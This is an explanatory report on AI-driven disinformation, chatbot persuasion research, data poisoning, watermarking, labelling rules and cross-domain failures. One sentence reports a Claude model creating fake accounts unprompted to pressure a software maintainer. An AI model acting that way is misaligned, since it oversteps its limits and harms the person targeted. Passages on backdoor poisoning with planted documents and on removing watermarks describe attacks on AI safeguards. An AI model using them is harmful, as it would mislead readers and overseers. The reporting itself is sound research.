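Schroeder and colleagues argue in *Science* that AI could remove the limits on campaigns like Russia's, which depended on paid staff and rigid scripts. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards shared goals while varying what they write. In their definition, the agents also adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

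The main danger they see is false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, so if one operator posts fifty comments that sound different, a reader may count one opinion as fifty. Existing detectors look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, so a swarm whose members post at different hours and in different styles would be harder to catch.

Deepfakes (realistic AI-made video, images or audio) already appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts that posted more than 1,000 comments in a Reddit debating forum. Members apparently didn't notice until the researchers told the moderators, who were furious. In July 2026, a Claude model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, which shows that an AI agent may use fake accounts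 without anyone asking it to.

The rest is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues write that one operator "could" run thousands of personas and that swarms "may" test millions of variations of a message, but they don't document a swarm with all five properties. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched". It warns that the danger extends beyond weakly governed countries, because a well-organised government or party can direct a swarm too.

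A swarm also needs accounts, and platforms can demand proof of identity or limit how often new accounts post. Platforms have mixed incentives to do this, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers, but a site full of obvious bots drives people away. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to keep manipulation at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it.

### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

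Researchers have tested belief far more thoroughly than the other steps. The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Averaged across the experimental conditions, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

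Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than one point to its persuasiveness. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence worked much better.

Models that made more factual claims were less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A campaign that uses these models to persuade people may therefore spread false claims without asking for them.

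Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with expert human persuaders in four experiments with an audience of 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

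AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The people being persuaded were also poor judges of accuracy, since their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

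People's choice of president is harder to influence than their opinions on policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The chatbot shifted support by only two or three points on a 100-point scale, though this was more than a typical political advertisement does. Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

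*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos. Both raised support by about the same amount for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents.

| Experiment | People | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
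| Lin and colleagues | Over 2,300 | 2–3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Chen and colleagues, first study | 5,198 | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 follow-up | 2,782 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

Chen and colleagues' figures are changes in the share of people who supported the policy, while the other rows show average movements on a scale. But the effect fades in every row. Human persuaders did worse in the 2026 follow-up, where their effect shrank from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. A single conversation in spring would probably have little effect on an autumn election. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, which matters more for people who talk to a chatbot every day.

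### Why reach limits the effect

All these experiments paid people to take part. Suppose a campaign instead invites 10 million people to talk to its chatbot. If 1% of them do and 5% of those change their minds, the chatbot will have persuaded 5,000 people. Doubling either percentage would raise that to 10,000. If a seventh of the effect lasts until the election, roughly the share left in the 2026 follow-up, the original 5,000 would fall to about 700.

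The 1% figure is realistic. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 typed at least two messages to the bot, even though this version offered them a dollar. At that rate, reaching 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That is a tiny share of the electorate, but Joe Biden's margins in the three closest states in 2020 totalled only about 43,000 votes. To decide an election like that one, a campaign would need enough of those 57,000 votes to be in the closest states.

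Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote won, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising. The comparison favors the chatbot because they assumed that it keeps all of its experimental effect in real life, while advertisements keep only 1%, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per vote.

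Companies that run popular chatbots have much less trouble reaching people. Hundreds of millions of people open one every week, some of them to ask about politics, and the developer decides which positions its model will argue for. Outsiders may find it harder to notice a slight political lean in a popular assistant than a large number of fake accounts. Such a lean could backfire, though, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is biased.

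### From belief to action

Changing someone's opinion is a different problem from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, a participant had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. Talking to the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

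The versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed but hadn't yet acted.

A campaign could therefore use AI to get its supporters to vote, donate or turn up at a protest without changing anyone's opinion, and an opinion survey wouldn't detect the effect. Signing a petition is easy, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could talk somebody into violence. Some harmful actions are also easy, such as withdrawing money from a bank after a false rumour.

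### Errors that nobody intended

A chatbot can misinform people without anyone trying to deceive them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including outdated facts.

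The broadcasters that tested AI assistants compete with them for audiences, so they have an interest in the result. Developers have since replaced the tested models, but a newer model can still guess when it doesn't know the answer.

How often an AI model misleads people depends on both its knowledge and its tendency to guess. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of questions. If it guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, 18% of all its answers are wrong. If it guesses wrongly on only 10% of the rest, 3% are wrong and 27% are "I don't know." People may prefer a model that always gives an answer, which gives developers a reason to tolerate guessing.

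A chatbot gives its answers in private, so its mistakes are harder to challenge than a newspaper's, which rivals and readers can see. If a popular model has the wrong date for an election, it can mislead thousands of people separately, a common-mode failure that journalists may never see. The fair comparison is with what people would otherwise have read, and Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

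### Polluted sources

Chatbots learn from the web and search it for current events, so people can try to influence their answers by filling the web with false material. Schroeder and colleagues call this "LLM grooming" and point to Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of sites. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human readers, which suggests they are meant for the software that collects text for AI models.

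How well this works is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found such claims in only 5% of the answers they collected. They thought chatbots cited Pravda mainly when reputable sources had written little on a subject. If so, the risk is greatest for small languages and obscure local disputes, and good local newspapers would help reduce it.

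Planting material in training data is slower, because it has no effect until a developer trains a new model on it, but it may not take many documents. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. It is probably much harder to make a model repeat a false claim that thousands of other documents contradict.

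AI output can also degrade later models that are trained on it. If one document in 1,000 contains a rare dialect word, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. If a model is trained on a sample without the word, and the next model is trained only on that model's output, the word is lost permanently. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this effect by repeatedly training a small language model on its predecessor's text. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval churches had turned into nonsense about jackrabbits.

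In that experiment, AI text mostly replaced the original text at each step. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoided collapse when new AI text was added to the original data instead. Developers still have the older human text, so a sudden collapse is unlikely. A gradual loss of rare facts and unusual views is more plausible and would be harder to notice.

### The dispute over the size of the harm

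Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. In their view, the few people who want it could already find plenty, and most people mainly follow mainstream news.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 27 viral pieces of AI-made content across the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024 and found no sign that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world that year and judged that half were not meant to deceive. Before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won with 63% of the vote.

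In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, in which more than nine million people had voted, after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner. The public evidence doesn't establish how much AI contributed or how many votes the campaign changed, but suspicion of manipulation was enough for the court to annul the result.

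Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns were using AI to hold text conversations with voters by 2026. One of these reports is a company's account of its own work in a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, which is poor evidence of how many votes such conversations win. Still, campaigns have moved from broadcasting fakes to methods closer to what the experiments tested, so the results of 2024 are weak evidence about the next few years.

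Other researchers think counting votes misses the main harms. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could bombard a journalist or local politician with abuse until they leave public life, and that platforms might recognise the campaign only afterwards. The public would lose a critic even if the campaign persuaded nobody.

People can also use the existence of AI fakes to deny real events. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally. People who stop believing anything are as hard to inform as people who believe a lie. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked false information among the five most severe AI risks, though the ranking reflects their estimates of future harm.

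The evidence on elections so far favours the sceptics. The evidence on trust and harassment is too thin to support either side, and a swarm can harm the people it targets even when exposure to fake news is low. Trust in the media was falling long before chatbots, which makes AI's contribution hard to isolate.

### Why this is harder to measure than a blackout

Investigators could time the Iberian blackout to the second, but researchers have no comparable way to record when someone stops trusting a newspaper. A voter usually has many reasons for a choice and may not remember the video or conversation that influenced it.

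Small effects also require very large studies to detect. Suppose a campaign shifts the vote by half a percentage point, enough to decide a close election. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A smaller study could therefore find no detectable effect even if the campaign changed the winner. Outside an experiment, researchers may have no unexposed group for comparison, because people who never saw a false story may have heard it from a colleague.

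Researchers could measure these effects better with data that companies already hold. Social media companies know which posts each user saw, and AI companies have records of conversations that outsiders can't read. Sharing this data raises privacy problems, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a pollster. But without some access, researchers have to estimate the effect of private conversations from studies of paid volunteers and the few fakes that became famous.

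## Labels, provenance and platform rules

Most safeguards for the information ecosystem are meant to show people where content came from before they act on it. Engineers can attach a signed record to a file, hide a mark in the content, or build software that guesses whether AI made it. None of these methods checks whether the content is true.

### Signed records

Provenance is a verifiable record of where content came from and how it was changed. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or image generator that follows it records statements about the picture, such as which device made it and whether AI was involved. It also computes a digital fingerprint, which no longer matches if somebody alters the picture, and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with free software.

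A missing provenance record proves nothing, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Even a valid record doesn't show that a scene was real, since a camera will correctly sign a photograph of a staged one. Bugs can also let a camera sign pictures it didn't take. In September 2025, Nikon revoked certificates for one model after a photographer got it to do this. Forgers can also paste the C2PA logo onto an unsigned image, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026).

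*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that checkers could deter people from removing provenance records only by treating unsigned content as suspect. Honest people would then need signed records too, which would disadvantage a witness who films an air raid with an old phone that can't create them.

### How software detects a text watermark

A watermark is part of the content, so it survives copying and pasting. A language model often has several equally good next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one with a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the preceding few words now determine the choice. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can test whether the words fit the pattern.

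A simpler kind of watermark shows the arithmetic. Suppose the key sorts the possible next words into a green half and a red half at every step, and the model leans towards green. A person who doesn't know the key picks green about half the time. For a text of n words, g of them green, the checker computes

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

which measures how far the count is above what chance predicts. If 130 of 200 words are green, z is about 4.2, and a person would reach that count by luck less than once in 50,000 texts. If 13 of 20 words are green, the share is the same, but a person would do that about one time in eight.

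Watermarks are also weak in code and factual passages, where the model has few words to choose between. A complete rewrite removes them. Anthropic's detector can't tell whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and it can't recognise text from other companies' models. For now only selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, can use it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Restricting access makes it harder for someone to keep editing a text until the mark disappears, but it also prevents ordinary readers from checking for the mark.

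Critics worry that watermarks make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's transparency code, replies that quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

Image watermarks are more durable. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists one that survives more than 99% of common edits, but adds that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to the model. Someone running an open-weight model can often simply turn the watermark off.

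### Detectors and false alarms

Detectors look for traces of AI in unmarked content. OpenAI withdrew its own text detector in July 2023, after reporting that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers.

The best detectors of AI-written text have improved a lot. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) found that one commercial detector made almost no errors on longer passages. But even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 100 of every 10,000 honest essays, so a detector's result alone is a poor reason to punish a student. Detectors for pictures and video do much worse outside the laboratory. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people had circulated, a standard performance score for open-source detectors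 was 45% to 50% lower than on older tests.

### Do labels survive posting?

Platforms can read the marks in a file and show users a label, but often don't. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169. It repeated the test in March 2026. That September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools, though YouTube accepted only the eight videos (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

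| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

Labelling has probably improved, although the second test was small and used different AI tools. Of the 17 files, 15 carried a signal that free tools could detect, so missing marks aren't the main cause of the remaining failures. Some platforms don't recognise the format another company uses. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

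Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts where they could. Most of the signed records and other metadata were gone, but the marks that Google's and OpenAI's checkers detect had survived. Anyone who saves such a file and posts it elsewhere therefore shares a picture with less evidence of its origin.

Nobody tried to hide anything in these tests. To see what happens outside such tests, the researchers searched for words such as "flood" and "war" and found 43 realistic fakes among 400 posts. Only 14 of the fakes had a platform label. The researchers counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

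### What labels do to belief

An "AI-generated" label describes how content was made, but many readers take it as a hint about whether the content is true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label lowered headline ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. A "false" label lowered them by 9.33 points. Readers assumed that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and the effect disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only polished the wording.

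Missing labels can mislead people too. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,354 people in which labels reduced belief in false claims shown with AI images. The labels also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled images. If platforms label only some fakes, the rest may look more trustworthy than they would if nothing were labelled.

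Even a label that people believe may not undo the harm. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. Most viewers still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including those who had read and believed a warning, though the framing of the task may explain part of this. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 92% of participants believed a label saying who wrote a political message, but labelling the message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. This doesn't necessarily mean the label failed, since AI authorship doesn't make a good argument worse.

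### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gets from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. Donald Trump's false claim about the crowd at Kamala Harris's rally is an example of the tactic.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2025) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true scandals as misinformation, using experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who did this won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when they had watched it on video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video became common, so video may no longer offer the same protection against false denials.

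Signed records could help here, because a politician would find it hard to deny a recording signed by a news camera. But they could also make unsigned recordings easier to deny, and these still include most of what bystanders film.

### Prompts, warnings, notes and chatbots

Other measures try to change what people share or believe, whether or not AI made the content. The cheapest is an accuracy prompt, which asks people to judge whether one headline is true before they see others. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 people and found that prompts reduced the intention to share false headlines by 10%. A platform would have to repeat the prompts, and users may learn to ignore them.

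Advance warnings, or "prebunking", teach people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed short videos as YouTube adverts, and viewers were about 5% better at recognising the techniques when tested within a day. In later experiments by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025), text and video versions could still work after a month, while the effect of games wore off faster. But people who recognise a trick in a quiz may still fall for it in a family chat group.

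Community notes, which X and Meta use, let volunteers add context to a post. On X, a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that posts got 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most sharing happened before the note appeared.

AI could shorten that delay. X began letting AI programs propose notes in 2025, with human raters still deciding which ones appear. In an experiment by Soham De and colleagues (2024), participants preferred a note that AI had combined from several human-written notes over the best existing note 75% of the time. But faster drafting doesn't speed up the rating, and raters could approve fluent notes that contain mistakes. Notes may also fail where they matter most, because a divided public may not agree on any correction.

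Chatbots have the largest and longest-lasting effect on belief. Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later, whereas in most chatbot experiments on political persuasion the effect faded within weeks. The effect may have lasted because the chatbot answered each person's reasons with specific facts. But few committed believers will volunteer to argue with a chatbot. Costello and colleagues also later found that a chatbot could persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

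### The rules in force

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking | Companies that supply generative AI | Put machine-readable marks in output | New systems since 2 August 2026, older ones since 2 December |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | Those who use AI to make deepfakes professionally | Tell the audience | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | Platforms with over 45 million monthly EU users | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Since August 2023 |
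| China's labelling measures | AI companies, platforms and users | Add visible labels and hidden metadata | Since September 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms | Remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request | Since May 2026 |

Companies that fail to mark AI output in the EU can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The ban in the title covers AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Following a voluntary code is a recognised way for companies to meet the labelling duties. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the next deadline is 2 February 2027, when companies must have a way to make their watermark detection work together.

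The AI Act leaves a gap in disclosure duties between the company whose AI is used to make a deepfake and the person who sees it. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and under the Commission's guidelines, a platform that only hosts a deepfake has no duty to disclose it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) partly fills the gap, but it lists labels only as one of the measures a platform might take.

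China requires platforms to check uploads for metadata and label content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. The US has no general federal labelling duty. More than half the states have laws on political deepfakes, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's, one because it restricted speech too broadly and the other because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

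### Who decides what is false?

If a government orders platforms to remove falsehoods, somebody has to decide what is false, and officials may be tempted to include what their critics say. Ordering a power company to prevent outages avoids this problem because everybody can agree on whether the power is on. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods lets ministers order corrections, and opposition politicians are among those who have received such orders. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that a statement doesn't lose free speech protection just because it is false.

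Many rules in democracies avoid judging whether content is true. Rules on conduct target behaviour, such as running a thousand fake accounts, whatever those accounts post. Critics object that the boundaries are vague, since real activists also coordinate their posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce risks to "civic discourse", and a cautious company may respond by removing lawful opinions. The Take It Down Act is narrower, but civil liberties groups warn that its 48-hour deadline encourages platforms to delete content before checking it.

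Transparency rules make platforms disclose information and leave the judgement to readers and researchers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, over misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers. The Commission didn't have to rule on whether any post was true, but US officials still denounced the fine as censorship. A more practical objection is that propagandists ignore the disclosure rules that honest people follow.

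Identity rules would make it harder for one operator to pose as many people. South Korea required large websites to verify commenters' identities from 2007, but its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that it had not clearly reduced illegal posts and had seriously harmed anonymous speech. Some researchers propose credentials that prove an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. These would protect dissidents better, provided they trust the issuer, but people could still sell or lend their credentials to such an operator.

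## How failures cross from one domain to another

A false story can move share prices before any platform has had time to label it. Shared information is one of four main links by which failures cross between domains:

- Physical dependence: one system needs what another produces, as card payments need electricity.
- Shared suppliers: a bank and an army may rent computers from the same cloud company.
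- Shared information: traders, bank customers and military commanders read the same news and social media.
- Political response: a government retaliates for an attack, which turns a utility's problem into a military one.

Political response is usually the slowest, because a government has to decide something first. That also makes it easier to stop.

### Payments without power

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows how a failure in critical infrastructure can disrupt finance, because electronic payments depend on electricity. *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) compares that Monday with 7 April, a similar day. From noon onwards, card payments fell by 55%, from €757 million to €340 million. Payments through Bizum, a Spanish service for sending money by phone, fell by more than 75%.

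Many small shops closed because their computers and scales had no power, and at the worst moments their card payments were down by more than 80%. Card terminals were a smaller problem, since their batteries last about a day in normal use. Large shops more often had generators, and some could also take cards offline, where the terminal checks the card's chip and PIN without contacting the bank. Fewer than 4% of cash machines had backup power.

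Phone networks failed more gradually. *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, reports that over 10% of Portuguese users had lost service within two hours. More than a third had none when the disruption peaked that evening, as batteries and generators ran down. In many parts of Spain, connections did not come back until two hours after the power did. The Portuguese telecoms regulator found that people on fixed lines had great difficulty reaching the emergency number, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025).

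The failure even reached places that kept their electricity. Carta (2025) found in *28A* that spending fell by 7% in the Balearic and Canary Islands, Ceuta and Melilla, partly because digital services there depended on the mainland.

But the systems that banks use to pay each other kept working. The main European ones run on computers in Italy and Germany, and the Spanish ones had the backup power their overseers require. Cremades and colleagues suggest extending offline card payments to more shops, which would require banks, card processors and regulators to agree on limits and on who bears the losses. In *How do we pay when the power goes out?*, González Constán (2026), also at the Bank of Spain, recommends cash as a fallback. Cash works well for people who already have some at home, but few can withdraw it once the power is off.

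### One cloud company, two kinds of customer

In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The US military also uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude for some intelligence work. An Iranian news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military. It isn't known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

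If the Iranian account is true, one customer's use of the cloud made the supplier a target, and other customers lost their service as a result. Although a bank can check its cloud company's fire precautions, it has no control over which armies the company works for.

Cloud companies run several separate sites in a region so that if one fails, another can take over. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes knocked out two of the three sites in the Emirates at once, which defeated the standard backup plans. Those plans work for a fire, which seldom starts at two sites on the same day, but a war can easily hit both.

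### False news and fast markets

Failures cross between domains fastest through shared information. At about 1 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injured president. The Dow Jones index fell 0.98% and the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value during a three-minute plunge (Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*). The agency had issued a correction by 1:12. The story never appeared on its own newswire (DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*), so a trader who checked there would have had good reason to doubt it.

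On 22 May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly went viral. Many observers thought AI had made it. The S&P 500 dropped about 0.3%, while gold and government bonds rose slightly, according to the Associated Press story in TribLive. The dip lasted ten minutes (The Star, *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*, 2023). Local authorities debunked the image within 20 minutes, Kertscher reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

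Two larger market swings did not involve a fake. On 7 April 2025, posts on X claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs, apparently because somebody had misinterpreted an adviser's televised remarks. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) traces the claim from an account with 850,000 followers to the broadcaster CNBC, and then to Reuters, which cited CNBC. A trader could have mistaken this single source for three. Share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18.

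On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, the US energy secretary wrongly posted that the navy had escorted a tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. US crude oil fell by as much as 19%, according to *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026), though other official statements were also moving prices that week. The secretary deleted the post, and his department blamed an incorrectly captioned video.

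The only one of these cases that probably involved AI had the smallest effect. The credibility of the source, the amount of money that depends on the claim and the time it takes to check it seem to matter more than whether AI was used. Anyone in Arlington could see that the Pentagon was not on fire, but nobody can confirm within ten minutes that a bank is solvent or that a warship is where a minister says it is.

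Politicians read the same feeds as traders, so false stories can reach them too. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake article that said Israel had threatened a nuclear attack. He reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and nothing further happened. The case shows that a fake story can lead a senior official to make a threat, but it doesn't show that one can lead an army to fire.

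### Would a rumour empty a bank?

In February 2025, the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published an experiment on bank rumours. They showed AI-generated content, such as fake news that customers' money was not safe, to 500 people in the UK. Afterwards, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely, according to Tech Monitor.

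From these answers, the researchers projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. That rate is about two-thirds of the share who had said they were likely to do so. At an average balance of £8,267, the withdrawals would total £3.3 million. The researchers also estimated that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million. According to Reuters' *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025), this second estimate combines average deposits, advertising prices and guesses about how many people would see the adverts.

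Nobody in the study moved any money, and people often don't do what they say they will. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments and found that a medium-to-large change in intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. The study's participants also looked at the material because researchers asked them to. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot, fewer than 1% of those who saw the advert used the chatbot. If only 1% of the people who saw a bank rumour took it in, 1,000 adverts would lead about four customers to move a total of about £33,000.

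The average balance was also far below the £85,000 that British deposit insurance then covered, so most of these customers had no financial reason to withdraw their money. OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classes the study as a hazard, a harm that might happen, because no bank run took place. The poll is decent evidence that such rumours alarm people, but the £1 million figure is almost useless as a forecast.

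Real cases suggest that a rumour can start a bank run only if the bank is already weak. Metro Bank disclosed a serious accounting error in January 2019. That May, a false WhatsApp message that it was about to close led customers in west London to queue for the contents of their safe deposit boxes. The bank survived. Silicon Valley Bank was also weak, and Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2024) found that Twitter posts by apparent depositors, some announcing that they would withdraw their money, rose sharply before it failed.

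### From a power cut to a missile

Imagine that hackers break into a power company and the lights go out across a city. People see fake notices that a large bank has lost its records, and customers rush to withdraw their money. The government blames a foreign state and bombs the hackers' base.

| Link | Condition it needs | Safeguard that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to long outage | Staff cannot run the equipment by hand | Practised manual operation |
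| Outage to false reports that people believe | Officials are silent or unreachable | Quick announcements on battery-powered radio |
| False reports to a bank run | The bank is weak or has many uninsured depositors | Deposit insurance and emergency lending |
| Run to military response | Leaders are sure who did it and feel they must act | Independent evidence before any use of force, and a hotline |

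AI could help at every link in the chain by writing the attack script, faking the notices, moving savings automatically and recommending targets. But it can't create all the conditions the chain depends on, such as a bank's depositors being uninsured.

The outage would also hinder the bank run. With mobile networks down, customers in the city couldn't open their banking apps, just as most people in Spain couldn't use Bizum during the blackout. The danger would come from withdrawals by customers elsewhere, or from withdrawals the next morning. In Spain, cash withdrawals the day after the blackout were 114% above normal, but the banks coped.

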